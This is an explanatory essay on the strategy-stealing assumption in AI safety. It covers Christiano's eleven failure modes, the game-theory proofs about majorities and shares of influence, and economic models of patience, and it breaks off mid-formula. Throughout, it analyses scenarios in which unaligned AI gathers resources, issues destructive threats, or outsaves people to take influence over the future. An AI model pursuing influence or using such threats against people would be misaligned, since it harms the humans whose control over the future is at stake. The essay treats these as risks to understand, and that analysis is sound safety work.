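# The strategy-stealing assumption and whether aligned AI serves long-run goals as well as short-run ones

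## What the assumption says and which long-run goals it concerns

The strategy-stealing assumption is an idea in AI safety about who will shape the long-run future once AI systems do much of the world's planning and work. Some of those systems may be "unaligned", meaning they pursue ends that no human chose, while others may be "aligned", meaning they faithfully serve the people who run them. The assumption is that people with aligned AI could do whatever an unaligned AI with similar resources could do to gain influence over the future. If that is right, people who hold most of the world's resources and work out how to build AI that tries to do what they want can expect to have most of the influence over the future too.

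Paul Christiano, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, named the idea in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). The phrase comes from the mathematics of games. In a symmetric game where an extra move never hurts, the second player cannot have a guaranteed win, because the first player could make any opening move and then follow the supposed winning strategy herself. She does this without copying her opponent, and Christiano likewise imagines an aligned AI using whatever procedure a rival would have used to find a plan, rather than watching the rival and imitating it.

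He supposes that unaligned AI controls 1% of the world's resources and humans control 99%, and he divides the humans into 99 groups, each with as much as the AI has. If every group gathers influence as effectively as the AI does, by symmetry all hundred contenders can expect equal influence, and the humans should end up with 99% of the influence over the future. (Jessica Taylor had already argued for this conclusion in a piece on coalitions in games with a fixed total payoff.) The symmetry depends on the strategy-stealing assumption, which is that for every strategy by which an unaligned AI could influence the long-run future, a group of humans of similar size has an analogous strategy that would win them a similar amount of flexible influence.

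Flexible influence means resources and control that people can decide how to use later. An AI whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, the stock example of an arbitrary goal, has a fixed use for its resources from the start. Humans do not yet know what they want in the long run, so they need resources that stay useful whatever they eventually decide. Suppose a city wants building permits issued quickly and low-lying districts safe from floods in 2080. No one knows today whether its residents in 2080 will want higher levees or would rather have moved uphill. A reserve fund, open land along the river and the legal power to rezone are useful either way, while a levee along today's shoreline is useful only if residents stay.

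Having influence does not guarantee a good result. The city could hold the fund and the land in 2080 and still flood. In the comments under Christiano's post, the alignment writer Wei Dai complained that people, himself included, confuse the assumption with a stronger claim, that capturing a fair share of influence would also lead to an acceptable outcome. The stronger claim is the one that matters to anyone who cares about long-run goals, and the argument from symmetry does not establish it.

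### Why it might be true

Christiano starts from a crude picture of the present in which many people with different preferences hold different amounts of influence. The long-term outcome depends on how much weight each set of preferences carries and on which outcomes are possible. He expects groups of agents to approach efficient outcomes eventually, because they could change an inefficient outcome to everyone's benefit, though he grants that bargaining sometimes fails. He thinks our actions hardly affect which outcomes are possible, since in the long term that depends on facts about distant stars. Settling space sooner would bring more resources within reach, but our decisions move the date by decades, while astronomical events take billions of years. Apart from the chance of extinction, then, present decisions mainly change the relative weight of different preferences.

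Agents' preferences affect outcomes largely because those agents control resources, and the case for the strategy-stealing assumption is strongest for gathering resources. An AI that makes money for a paperclip maximiser could make the same trades for somebody else and earn the same amount, with only the bank account changed. Most kinds of resource gathering look similar.

Other strategies are harder to match. Someone might favour collaborators who share her values. Her opponents can do the same only if their values are at least as common as hers, so a majority can steal this strategy from a minority, but not vice versa. That suits the humans in Christiano's example, who are the majority. A parliament's obscure rules might also allow a manoeuvre that favours one set of values and has no counterpart for anyone else. The only remedy is for the whole group to keep the option of setting up a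 different parliament, and Christiano is unsure whether even that would be enough. He has no clean argument for the assumption, but he thinks it is plausible enough to serve as a default, so the useful work is to look for ways it could fail.

The step about distant stars looks much weaker when the goal lies decades away rather than aeons. What the city does in the next ten years will settle much of what is possible in 2080. Once houses cover the flood plain, no later shift in the weight of preferences will clear it cheaply. Dai raised a related worry: an unaligned AI might use up resources that matter for human goals to get ones that matter for its own, an aligned AI would do the same to keep up, and people would learn too late what they had needed. He then withdrew the point, because Christiano regards the scramble for influence as an interim period that ends before anyone draws on most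 of the universe's resources. That answer is reasonable for the universe, but a city has only one flood plain, and the houses go up during the interim. So the positive case gives good support to goals that money can still buy late, but rather less to goals that depend on keeping a particular thing intact from the start.

### Eleven ways it might fail

Christiano then listed eleven possible failures of the assumption, which the table gives in his order. "Yes" in the last column marks a failure that would handicap a goal because its outcome comes late, or because nobody can yet state the goal or check progress towards it.

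| | Failure | What goes wrong | Long-run goals? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | AI alignment | People can build smart AI but cannot point it at what they want | Yes |
| 2 | Value drift over generations | Successors do not share the values of those who planned for them | Yes |
| 3 | Other alignment problems | Institutions may work better when they pursue short-term metrics | Yes |
| 4 | Human fragility | People must survive to say what they want; a paperclip maximiser has no such burden | In part |
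| 5 | Persuasion as fragility | A rival can redirect an aligned AI by changing what its owner wants | In part |
| 6 | Asymmetric persuasion | Simple ideologies may win converts more easily than subtle values | Yes |
| 7 | Value-sensitive bargaining | A minority threatens destruction, and the majority cannot copy the threat | No |
| 8 | Recklessness | Actors who do not mind catastrophe can take gambles that others cannot | In part |
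| 9 | Coordination | Groups with simpler goals find it easier to act together | Yes |
| 10 | Simulations | Some of our influence may run through simulated civilisations, where the argument may not carry over | No |
| 11 | Short-term preferences | People also want things now, and pay for them | Yes |

Several of the failures marked "yes" share a cause, which Lukas Finnveden pointed out in the comments under Christiano's post. Some goals make influence intrinsically easier to gather. A goal that people can check is easier to build AI and institutions for, and a simple goal is easier for allies to rally around. The city, for example, can check its permit times every Monday but has no comparable number for flood safety in 2080.

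Christiano's remarks on institutions come closest to the city's problem. He suggests that if large groups of people are much more effective when they pursue something like a short-term metric, society may end up optimising for that. He refers to "generalizations" of short-term metrics because an exclusive focus on the short term can correct itself over the very long run. He is fairly relaxed about the danger because he considers institutions much weaker than humans at present. But correction over the very long run is little help to a city with a deadline, where the flood itself might well be what forces the correction.

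Christiano considers value drift the most obvious way in which strategy-stealing has failed historically. A sixteenth-century nobleman with specific wishes about the future had no clear way to act on them. If he merely thought that later generations would be wiser and should get what they want, he only had to wait and make sure that civilisation did nothing rash. Christiano worries about drift between generations perhaps a tenth as much as about other kinds, partly because he feels an obligation to his successors much like the one his predecessors met, and partly because he thinks machines may well make most decisions within sixty years, which would make the handover between generations optional. A city council that sets aside riverside land today has more reason to worry, because the council of 2055 may sell it.

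Christiano concluded from the list that the assumption is not really true but is a good enough approximation to reason with. The AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz praised the post as even-handed, but it persuaded him that the assumption is mostly false. He thought the unaligned side would gain more influence than its resources would suggest even under nearly ideal conditions, and the events of 2020 made him doubt that humanity would come close to such conditions. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, also liked the details but thought the post should have concluded that the assumption is more or less totally false and not worth further thought. He argued that unaligned AIs can start pandemics and wreck food supplies, while people with aligned AIs mostly cannot respond the same way. He added that people also quarrel, obey laws and taboos, and accept weaker AI for the sake of safety.

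Three careful readers thus took the same list in two directions, and I doubt that they disagree much about any single item on it.

Christiano, Mowshowitz and Byrnes differ over how to use the list of failures. Christiano told Dai that he wanted an assumption to use in arguments, as in "given strategy-stealing, this design for an AI would turn out all right", and for that purpose each failure is a separate problem to fix. Mowshowitz and Byrnes read the list as a forecast, which means counting all the failures together. Their strongest points concern violence and disorder. Even if those points are right, they don't settle whether aligned AI helps flood safety as much as it helps permits.

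### Two readings of the assumption

People have used the phrase "strategy-stealing assumption" for two claims that need different evidence. The first, Christiano's rivalry reading, is that people with aligned AI can gather as much influence as an unaligned AI with the same resources. The second, the single-AI reading, is that an AI serving a principal (the person or group it acts for) with several goals advances all of them about equally well, whether or not it has a rival. Evan Hubinger's *Operationalizing compatibility with strategy stealing* (2020) gives a formal version of this second property, called value-neutrality.

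The city could pass either test and fail the other. Suppose an unaligned AI starts buying up the flood plain. The city's own AI might outbid it every time, which satisfies the rivalry reading, but still leave the city without a sound plan for the land, because it is excellent at processing permits and poor at judging what will keep the water out in 2080. If the city's AI were instead equally mediocre at permits and flood planning, it would be neutral between the city's goals but would lose the land to the unaligned AI.

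Hubinger has acknowledged wavering between the two readings, and has given a reason why they may coincide in practice. He expects most early advanced AIs to closely resemble one another, since copying a working system is easier than designing a new one. If builders and flood-plain residents all use copies of an AI that is better at speeding up permits, the builders gain more from it. They grow richer and have more say in the city, so the AI's uneven abilities give one group an advantage over another. This inference depends on the systems being similar, because if they differ a great deal, evidence about one is little help in predicting who would win a contest.

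Whether an aligned AI can be uneven in this way depends on what "aligned" means. Christiano (2018), in *Clarifying “AI Alignment”*, deliberately defined it narrowly. An AI is aligned with an operator when it is trying to do what the operator wants it to do. This definition, called intent alignment, covers the AI's motives but not its knowledge or ability. In his example, an assistant goes to buy apples because she believes her employer likes them, when the employer in fact prefers oranges. Christiano counts her as aligned because she is trying to do what her employer wants. Learning more about the employer would make her a better assistant, but not a more aligned one.

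Intent alignment alone therefore does not ensure that an AI serves long-run goals as well as short-run ones. The city's AI may sincerely try to keep the low districts safe and be wrong about hydrology or about what residents would want. Christiano adds that an aligned AI would also try to find out what people want, weighing how much a decision matters and how confident it is against the annoyance of being asked. Asking helps more with permits than with floods, because an official can say this afternoon whether she likes the new application form, but many of the people who will live by the river in 2080 have not been born.

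Christiano called the definition "extremely imprecise" and thought the phrase "what H wants", where H is the operator, was even more troublesome than the word "trying". This imprecision does little harm when people can state and check the goal, but it is a large part of the difficulty with long-run goals.

### Four things called "long"

Much of the confusion about long-run goals comes from the word "long", which covers at least four different things.

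A long task need not serve a long-run goal. Researchers measure an AI's task horizon as the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that it completes at a stated success rate. Rebuilding the software in a council's permit office might take a team a year and only make permits faster, while a clerk could draft a one-line ban on building below a certain elevation in a morning, and that ban might benefit residents in 2080 more than anything else the council does. The ability to work unaided for months therefore doesn't by itself make an AI better at serving long-run goals.

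Feedback delay is the time between an action and the moment when anyone can tell whether it served the goal. For permits it is weeks. For a levee it may last until the first great storm, or forever if the storm never comes. The delay is usually longer for outcomes further in the future, but not always. Inspectors can see every year whether the riverside land is still empty, so one part of a distant goal gives early feedback. And a permit issued today for a house on contaminated ground may start causing harm within months, yet nobody may trace that harm for twenty years.

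In what follows, a long-run goal is one whose valued outcome lies years or more ahead, regardless of how long the tasks that serve it take. Flood safety in 2080 is a long-run goal, but issuing permits quickly is not, even if it takes a decade of reform to achieve.

The last sense concerns the gap between what people say they want now and their preferences-on-reflection, meaning what they would want after adequate thought and information. This gap does not depend on when the outcome occurs. A resident may demand a permit for a riverside extension and, after an hour with the flood maps, no longer want it, even though the plan and its date are the same. Christiano told the podcast host Daniel Filan (2021) that the way people come to decide what they want frightens him as a risk in its own right, separate from misaligned AI. A society that reasons its way to bad values will by construction be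 content with them, and there is nobody outside it to call for another attempt. AI is relevant because it changes how people talk and think together. Christiano added that if the world with AI and the world without it arrived at different views of the good, he would not know which to trust.

These senses were confused almost as soon as Christiano's post appeared. He had described the AI he hoped to build as one that respects its user's "short-term preferences", and readers asked how such an AI could compete with one that plans for the distant future. Issa Rice, commenting on the post, listed six ways in which a preference might be short or long. They included the time it concerns, the amount of reflection behind it, whether the AI judges one action at a time or optimises towards a goal, how far the AI searches for consequences, and whether a person could understand the AI's reasons or only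 run some procedure for evaluating them. Christiano replied that by "short" he meant that the preference concerns the near future and that the AI judges one action at a time. As for reflection, he wanted the long version, which is the preference the user would hold after thinking.

Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher, objected that an AI of this kind would feed people sweets, because even on reflection they like the taste and refrain only because of later consequences. Christiano answered that he had in mind near-term control, knowledge and resources, not pleasures valued for their own sake. People rank what happens soon partly by what it leads to. His idea of a short-term preference was closer to "Make me money, and then make sure that I remain in control" of it. In the city example, the AI's job this year is to build up the fund, keep the land open and keep officials informed, and people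 still make the decision about 2080.

Dai still saw a basic tension between deferring to a user's short-term preferences and succeeding in the long run, because users make mistakes that an ideal strategist would not, including mistakes about which resources are worth having. For example, officials who have never heard of upstream water rights will not ask their AI to acquire any. Christiano answered that a user who expects other agents' resources to prove more useful would want the AI to gather those instead, so an AI that understood the user would do so. Dai replied that a chess player facing a superhuman program may know that it is taking up better positions, but can use that knowledge only by handing every move to a program of her own.

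Christiano's answer works when the city can recognise a good holding once its AI points it out, as it can with money and land. If the city can't see why water rights are worth holding, the AI must either act on its own estimate of what the city would want after reflection, using reasoning that officials can't follow, or leave the rights to someone else.

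## What game theory proves about majorities and influence

Whether a majority can keep its share of influence is partly a mathematical question, and mathematicians have settled some simplified versions of it. The oldest result concerns two-player board games. In the 1940s, John Nash proved that the first player can always win at Hex, a game in which Red and Blue take turns colouring the cells of a hexagonal grid. Red wins by joining the top of the board to the bottom, and Blue wins by joining left to right. Once the board is full, exactly one of them has succeeded, so there are no draws.

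Suppose that Red moves first and that Blue has a strategy that wins against anything Red does. Red colours any cell. She then ignores that cell and plays as if she were moving second, answering each of Blue's moves with Blue's winning strategy (with the board turned so that her edges take the place of his). If the strategy requires a cell she already holds, she colours any other free cell and ignores that one instead. Her spare cell can only help her connect, so she wins. This contradicts the assumption that Blue's strategy always wins, so Blue has no such strategy. Since one of the two players must have a winning strategy in a finite game without draws, Red has it.

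The proof requires that both players have the same moves with the same results, since otherwise Red could not use Blue's strategy, and that an extra move never hurts. Chess breaks the second condition. In some positions, called zugzwang, the player whose turn it is would rather pass, but the rules forbid it. Claude Shannon observed that if chess allowed passing, White could secure at least a draw by playing a winning move if one existed and passing otherwise. Go does allow passing, but since the 1930s the player who moves second has usually received compensation points, called komi. A first player who passes to take over her opponent's position does not get those points, so the proof fails. Where draws are possible, as in tic-tac-toe, the argument shows only that the second player cannot force a win.

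### Knowing that a strategy exists

Nash's proof does not identify Red's winning moves. Bodwin and Grossman (2019), in *Strategy-Stealing is Non-Constructive*, asked whether someone could always use such a proof to find the moves. A simple case suggests that they could not. Any game without draws can be given an extra opening move, in which the first player chooses which side to play. She can then win, because one of the sides has a winning strategy, but to know which side to choose she would have to solve the original game.

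That example is artificial, so Bodwin and Grossman also studied games much closer to Hex. Two players take turns claiming items from a common pool. Each player has a list of winning sets, with the same structure as the other's list, and wins by completing any set on it. Bodwin and Grossman proved that finding a winning first move in such games is PSPACE-hard, even when draws are impossible. This means it is at least as hard as every problem that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. Most computer scientists believe that no fast general method exists for such problems.

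The proof starts from a partly filled Hex board, for which earlier work had shown that deciding the winner is already this hard. It uses two copies of the board and adds two tokens, r and b. A player wins by holding both tokens, by holding r and completing a red connection on either copy, or by holding b and completing a blue connection on both copies. Taking b is the only winning opening if Blue would win from the original position, and a mistake if Red would. So anyone who could reliably find a winning opening could also decide who wins on the original board. The proof uses two copies because in some positions whoever moves next wins, and with only one copy, either token would then be a good opening.

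The strategy-stealing assumption is also a claim that a matching strategy exists, but people benefit only if they or their AI can find that strategy. Dai's worry about users who cannot follow a superhuman plan applies here too. Christiano answered in part that the AI would learn from an even smarter AI, whose estimates of which resources are worth having would reflect everything unaligned AIs know about their value.

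Given the hardness result, a proof that a good strategy exists is not evidence that any particular group will find it. The result does not by itself favour either side of that exchange, because an unaligned AI faces the same search. The theorem also concerns the worst cases in a large family of games, and in some of these games anyone could find a good opening.

### Taylor's two theorems

The contest for influence differs from Hex in that many parties act at once and can divide the prize. Christiano therefore relied on theorems that Jessica Taylor had proved about unit-sum games, in which the players' payoffs always add up to one. Each of *n* players chooses an action *a*, and there is also some fact *X* about the world that nobody knows. Player *i* receives a share *s* that depends on *X* and on everyone's actions:

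*sᵢ*(*X*, *a*₁, …, *aₙ*) ≥ 0, and *s*₁ + … + *sₙ* = 1.

The game is symmetric if swapping the players' actions swaps their shares, so the rules give no player an advantage. A coalition is a set of players who choose their actions together and may randomise jointly.

Taylor first showed that a bare majority can sometimes take nearly everything. Suppose there are 100 players and 1,000 possible actions, and the players who chose the most popular action split the whole prize equally. A coalition of 51 picks an action at random and all its members play it, so their action is always the most popular. Each of the 49 outsiders has a one in a thousand chance of guessing it, and a correct guess is worth at most a fiftieth of the prize, so together they can expect less than a thousandth of the prize. Adding more actions can make their expected share arbitrarily small, so no strategy can guarantee a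 minority a decent share in every symmetric unit-sum game.

Her other theorem is the basis for the strategy-stealing assumption. If a coalition contains at least (*k* − 1)/*k* of the players, for some whole number *k* above one, and knows everyone else's policies, it can guarantee itself an expected share of at least (*k* − 1)/*k*, whatever *X* is.

To see why, we can treat all the outsiders as a single rival coalition, which contains at most 1/*k* of the players. The majority splits into *k* − 1 teams, each as large as the rival, and any leftover members do as they please. Each team chooses its actions independently, using the same probabilities as the rival. All *k* groups are the same size and behave in the same way, so by symmetry they have the same expected share. These shares cannot add up to more than one, so the rival's expected share is at most 1/*k*, and everything else goes to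 the majority. In Christiano's example, *k* is 100, the unaligned AI is the rival, and the 99 human groups are the teams.

The majority needs to know the rival's policy, meaning the probabilities with which the rival acts, but it doesn't need to know *X* or see what the rival actually does. It also doesn't need to be better organised than the rival, because only the members of each team have to act together, and each team is no larger than the rival. This partly answers the complaint that humans quarrel too much to compete, since the 99 groups can quarrel with one another as long as each is as united as the AI. But if influence were spread evenly over the world's population, each group would contain about 80 million people, and few groups of that size have ever followed one plan.

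Taylor also noted that an action in her games means the same thing whoever takes it, whereas in life the best way to gain resources depends on one's circumstances. For example, at most one party can benefit from advice to buy a particular piece of land. She suggested treating an action as a way of turning one's circumstances into a plan for gathering resources, but said it was not obvious how to interpret another agent's policy this way in order to copy it. This is a serious gap because the whole proof consists of copying another agent's policy.

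### A majority that loses

The theorem guarantees (*k* − 1)/*k* to a coalition whose true size may be somewhat larger. Stuart Armstrong found that no proof can close this gap, because a majority can lose a symmetric game in which one side's gains are the other's losses. In the simplest example, which a commenter proposed, five players each choose red or blue. Everyone who chose the more popular colour pays 1, and those who chose the less popular colour split the money.

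If two of the five players form a coalition and choose different colours, the other three always lose as a group, even if they see the pair's choices before making their own. If all three choose blue, the four blue players pay 1 each and the lone red player collects 4, so the pair gains 3 and the trio loses 3. If two of the trio choose blue and one chooses red, the three blue players pay 1 each and the two red players collect 1.5 each, so the pair gains 0.5 and the trio loses 0.5. Reversing the colours gives the same results.

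Two of the trio can do as well as the pair by copying them. One chooses red, the other blue, and together they also gain 0.5. But the third member has no partner and loses 1. If we add 1 to every payoff and divide by five, the game becomes unit-sum, and the trio, who are three-fifths of the players, receive exactly half the prize, which is all that Taylor's theorem guarantees them.

The trio is hurt by having members who do not fit into a complete copy of the rival, not by being a majority. In the same game with seven players, a coalition of four can put two members on each colour and beat the other three. In larger versions of the game, coalitions of nearly two-thirds of the players can be held to half the prize, but the possible shortfall shrinks quickly as the majority grows, so the counterexample matters mainly in nearly even contests. The shortfall is never more than 1/(*k*(*k* + 1))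 of the prize, which is a sixth when *k* is two and less than a hundredth when *k* is ten. In Christiano's example, the 99 groups match the AI exactly, so nobody is left over.

It also shows why a majority might break up. Two members of the trio can agree to share gains and losses only with each other, which leaves the third to bear the whole loss. Splitting the loss three ways would prevent this, but the two who profit by leaving have no reason to agree to it.

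### When the prize can shrink

These results about coalitions all assume that the total is fixed. In a later discussion thread, Dai argued that it obviously isn't fixed in the real world, and he built a small game to show the consequences.

Two players, A and B, want a prize that at most one of them can win. Each values winning at 3 and both players losing at 0. A values a victory by B at 2, but B values a victory by A at 0. A can press a button, pass or surrender. Pressing ends the game, with a 60% chance that A wins and a 40% chance that both lose. Surrendering gives B the victory. If A passes, B has the same three options, and pressing gives B a 60% chance of winning. If B also passes, each has a 50% chance of winning.

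B moves last, so we start there. Pressing is worth 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 to B, passing is worth 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, and surrendering is worth nothing, so B would press. A can predict this and compares three numbers:

| A's choice | What happens | Value to A |
|---|---|---|
| Press | 60% chance that A wins | 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 |
| Pass | B presses, with a 60% chance that B wins | 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 |
| Surrender | B wins for certain | 2 |

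Nobody presses the button. A, the more cautious player, surrenders the prize because she would rather B have it than risk neither of them getting it.

A has the same button as B and can use it first. Her disadvantage comes entirely from caring about something that B is willing to put at risk. If both players had A's preferences, both would pass, and each would have an even chance of winning and an expected payoff of 2.5. If both had B's preferences, A would press at once and win 60% of the time. The players' payoffs add up to 3 if A wins, 5 if B wins and 0 if both lose, so Taylor's theorems do not apply.

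Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher whom Dai had named as taking the assumption seriously, replied that the game leaves out what matters most to people with long-run goals. He argued that if alignment were almost completely solved, such people would mainly care about resources in the distant future. The contest for those resources is mostly unit-sum, with a few exceptions such as vacuum decay, a hypothetical physical event that would destroy the universe as we know it. He accepted that people might have to do unpleasant things to defend their share, such as living in a shelter sealed against engineered diseases.

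Dai answered that even the total value of distant resources is not fixed. Wars could destroy a good part of the resources. Some uses of matter might become more valuable per kilogram as one owner gets more of it, so dividing it among several owners would reduce the total value. The economist Robin Hanson had described how settlers racing across space could burn most of what they find to reach the next place first.

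Dai modelled this race with two galaxies. Each side owns half of the first galaxy and burns an amount *c* of it to compete for the second, and their shares of the second galaxy are proportional to what they burn. Side A ends up with

*U* = (0.5 − *c*_A) + *c*_A/(*c*_A + *c*_B).

A gains from burning more until the last unit burned wins one unit of the second galaxy, which happens when *c*_B/(*c*_A + *c*_B)² = 1. The sides are alike and burn equal amounts, so the condition becomes 1/(4*c*) = 1 and *c* is 0.25. Each side burns half of what it had, wins half of the second galaxy and ends with 0.75, whereas each would have ended with 1 if they had agreed to split the second galaxy.

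This game breaks the unit-sum condition without giving either side an advantage, since both end up with half of whatever remains. Strategy-stealing still works in Christiano's sense, but keeping one's share this way means burning resources, and the loss grows with the number of contestants. With Christiano's hundred equal contenders in Dai's formula, each owns 0.01 of the first galaxy and burns 0.0099 of it. Together they burn 99% of that galaxy, and the 99 human groups keep 99% of what is left.

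Suppose instead that the humans act as one bloc against the AI. The AI burns its entire 0.01, and the humans' best reply is to burn 0.09. Uniting leaves the humans with 1.8 rather than about 1, but the AI takes a tenth of the second galaxy after starting with a hundredth of the first. People's share of influence can thus fall while their resources grow, and a theorem about shares does not establish which of the two they should want.

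Greenblatt doubted that such a race would use up many resources. His impression was that probes can be sent at nearly the maximum possible speed for a tiny fraction of the resources available, so spending more gains little, though he said he had not looked into it seriously. Another participant added that once a ship is travelling very close to the speed of light, going slightly faster hardly helps. Dai replied that the contestants could send more ships instead, including warships, and that if ships could only travel between neighbouring galaxies, the settlers of each new region would have new targets to race for.

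Dai and Greenblatt disagreed about how much territory an extra unit of effort gains. Dai's formula assumes that doubling a side's effort doubles the ratio of its share to its rival's. If doubling it raised that ratio by only about 7%, each side would burn 0.025 rather than 0.25, and Greenblatt would be nearly right to call the contest unit-sum. Neither of them knew the physics that would settle the question.

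Greenblatt's condition that alignment be solved matters at least as much. In an earlier exchange, he imagined two AI companies in a winner-take-all race. Company A only wants AI systems descended from its own to hold power, while company B wants its human members to control as many resources as possible. B starts anywhere from three months behind to three months ahead, with every lead equally likely. If alignment is solved, B's AI can seek power just as A's does and still let people decide later how to use it, so B has almost a 50% chance of winning. If alignment is not solved, B might spend a month on safety work that has a 50% chance of succeeding. B then wins only if it started more than a month ahead, which has a 1/3 chance, and the safety work succeeds, so its overall chance falls to 1/6. Greenblatt's critic in that exchange expected such delays and risks to recur for as long as the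 competition lasted, which would make B's position even worse.

### Threats, gambles and quarrels

One participant in Dai's thread thought Dai was attacking a position that few people hold, and said that people who mention strategy-stealing usually want to find specific reasons why it fails in a given situation and estimate how much they matter. The participant counted only two of Christiano's eleven failures as coming from a total that is not fixed. Finnveden's sorting of the list identifies the same two, value-sensitive bargaining and recklessness. The reply fairly describes careful users, but another participant complained that people often cite the assumption as if it were a theorem, and the theorems above are too narrow to support that.

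Value-sensitive bargaining is Dai's button game with the threat made openly. A minority that does not mind destruction can demand a larger share in exchange for leaving the world intact. The majority could make the same threat, but nobody would believe it, because carrying it out would destroy what the majority wants. Greenblatt expected the parties to negotiate their way out of most such conflicts. In the button game, though, negotiation would change nothing, because the players already avoid the risky option and no other outcome would make one of them better off without making the other worse off. Even if an agreement prevents the destruction, it can still favor whoever was more willing to risk it.

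A group with ordinary values can still have reason to be reckless. Finnveden pointed out that small groups have less reason than large ones to contribute to public goods such as a low risk of extinction. Suppose a gamble would add one percentage point to a group's share of the future but carry a 5% chance of ending civilisation. A group with 1% of the influence would raise its expected share from 1% to 1.9% by taking the gamble. A group with 50% would see its expected share fall to about 48.5%, so it refuses. The large group could copy the small group's strategy by splitting into fifty small groups that each take the gamble, as Taylor's proof would recommend, but civilisation would have less than an 8% chance of surviving all fifty gambles. Finnveden also noted that some groups may want others to have less, and those groups gain from shrinking the total even if their own holdings stay the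 same.

Coordination is a separate problem, because it would remain even if the total were fixed. Christiano worried that groups with simple goals can act together more easily. Taylor's theorem allows the majority to be divided into teams but assumes that each team can follow a single policy. An unaligned AI running thousands of copies of itself with one goal might do that without effort, whereas a human team has to negotiate what its policy should aim for. In the galaxy race, teams also have a reason to coordinate with one another, because separate teams burn resources competing.

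### What changes when the goal is distant

The Hex proof, Taylor's theorems and Armstrong's counterexample do not model time. The players receive their shares at the end, and the results do not depend on how they use them. A city that wins 30% of the available resources has the same share whether it wants faster permits this year or dry streets in 2080. To that extent, the theorems support long-run and short-run goals equally. They also leave out differences in how much the contestants save, so they do not address Joe Carlsmith's argument that values focused on expansion for its own sake may outcompete better ones.

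Greenblatt's defence, however, works only for very distant goals. Someone who cares about the use of remote galaxies can accept a contest that wastes much of the Earth's wealth this century, because that wealth is a tiny part of what she hopes to gain. The city cannot accept such a contest, because any money it spends on outbidding a rival between now and 2080 cannot go to pumps and levees, and the resources of other galaxies will not arrive in time to replace it.

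Threats work on short-run goals too. A contractor who can shut down the permit software this afternoon can threaten the city as effectively as one who can sabotage a levee. With gambles, it matters a great deal when the harm arrives. Suppose a developer plans to sell every house within five years, and a cheaper drainage system would save him a lot of money but carry a one in ten chance of ruining the district by 2080. He loses nothing by taking that gamble. The city, which wants the district still standing in 2080, is in A's position in the button game. A long-run goal exposes its holder to gambles by every rival whose interest ends sooner, even when the two have equal resources and equally capable AI.

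## What happens to people who also spend on the present

The eleventh way Christiano says the strategy-stealing assumption could fail is that people care about much besides their influence over the long-run future. They may therefore put less of what they own towards that influence than a rival does, even if their AI invests just as well. For example, a city that wants to avoid flooding in 2080 also has to run buses and issue permits this year, and it spends most of its money on things like these, while an unaligned AI with a single distant goal has no such expenses.

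His example keeps the earlier split of 1% for the AI and 99% for people, but the AI spends everything on influencing the future and people spend a tenth. The AI's share of the influence is then

0.01 / (0.01 + 0.099) ≈ 0.092,

or about 9%, which Christiano rounds to 10%. He added that the difference could go beyond budgets, since someone who cared only about the future might accept more hardship to defend herself, or expand more ruthlessly.

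He nevertheless called this a one-time advantage that leaves the basic dynamics of strategy-stealing unchanged. He set aside what people want for the present and counted only their long-term preferences. Those preferences carry less weight than people's wealth suggests, but the argument from symmetry still applies to them. He also thought a majority could take the advantage back, for instance by taxing savers.

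### One loss, or a loss every year

Suppose people put a tenth of what they own into a fund that nobody touches, and eventually spend the rest. The fund starts out 9.9 times as large as the unaligned AI's holdings, and it stays that way because both earn the same return. Once people have spent the rest, the AI's share settles at 9%, so Christiano is right that the loss happens once.

Without such a fund, the result is different. Say that all investments return 10% a year, the AI reinvests everything, and people consume half their return. The AI's holdings grow by 10% a year and people's by 5%, so the ratio between them shifts by a factor of 1.10/1.05 each year. To reach equality from 1:99, it has to shift 99-fold, which takes

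*t* = ln 99 / ln(1.10/1.05) ≈ 99 years.

| Years | AI's share | People's holdings, as a multiple of what they began with |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1 |
| 50 | 9% | 11 |
| 99 | 50% | 125 |
| 150 | 92% | 1,500 |
| 200 | 99% | 17,000 |

In Christiano's calculation, the AI has a 9% share after fifty years, and its share keeps rising. If people consumed only a tenth of their return, the AI would take about 500 years to match their share. If investments returned 100% a year and people consumed half of that, it would take 16 years.

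The AI's advantage stops growing only if saving rates converge or some people already save as much as the AI does. People who reinvest everything keep pace with the AI indefinitely, so humans as a whole keep at least as much influence relative to the AI as those people had at the start. Everyone else loses influence to both those people and the AI.

Taxing savers can stop the AI's share of wealth from growing. An annual levy at rate τ on the AI's holdings slows their growth to the rate of people's holdings when 1.10 × (1 − τ) = 1.05, so τ is about 4.5%, which takes half the AI's return. A levy at that rate does little to reverse the AI's earlier gains. If people introduce it in year fifty and consume the proceeds, the AI keeps its 9% share. The rate also has to rise with the return on investment. At returns of 100% a year, the annual levy must take a quarter of the AI's holdings.

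### Why patience wins in economic models

Economists have worked on a version of this problem since 1928, when Frank Ramsey ended a paper on saving with the conjecture that society would divide into two classes, the thrifty "enjoying bliss" and the improvident living at subsistence level. Becker (1980), in *On the Long-Run Steady State in a Simple Dynamic Model of Equilibrium*, confirmed this for an economy that has stopped changing. Mitra and Sorger (2013), in *On Ramsey's conjecture*, proved that the economy reaches that state from any starting point.

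The model economy has a fixed number of households that live forever, earn the same wage, and cannot borrow. Firms compete, and each extra unit of capital adds less output than the one before, so the return on saving falls as capital accumulates. Households foresee prices correctly, and each has its own constant rate of impatience, which is the return it needs before it will postpone consumption.

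If two households have discount rates of 3% and 5%, both have reason to postpone some consumption while capital returns 6% after wear and tear. As capital accumulates and the return drops below 5%, the less patient household would rather consume sooner. Once the return reaches 3%, only the more patient household still wants to hold capital. Mitra and Sorger showed that after some finite time the most patient household owns all the capital and the rest live on their wages.

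The size of the gap in patience and the initial division of wealth don't affect who ends up with the capital. They can affect how long it takes, and the theorem gives no date. The result can fail if time passes in separate periods rather than continuously. In some examples, an impatient household never runs out of capital for good, and in another, the most patient household's capital keeps falling back to zero.

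What happens to less patient people depends on whether they can borrow against their future wages. Bewley proved in 1982 that when households can borrow freely, everyone except the most patient eventually consumes nothing, because they can pledge their future wages as well as what they already own. Newcomers can make the outcome less extreme. Bouché and Pakhnin, in *Heterogeneous Patience, Population Growth, and Wealth Accumulation*, studied an economy where people keep arriving with no capital, and where capital and labour are substitutes. Depending on the conditions, either the most patient still own all the capital or less patient people keep some of it.

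Patience is not the only thing that counts when the future is uncertain. In *The Market Organism* (2006), Blume and Easley considered traders who live forever, receive goods each period and can buy claims on every possible event. They gave each trader a survival index,

*s* = log β − *I*,

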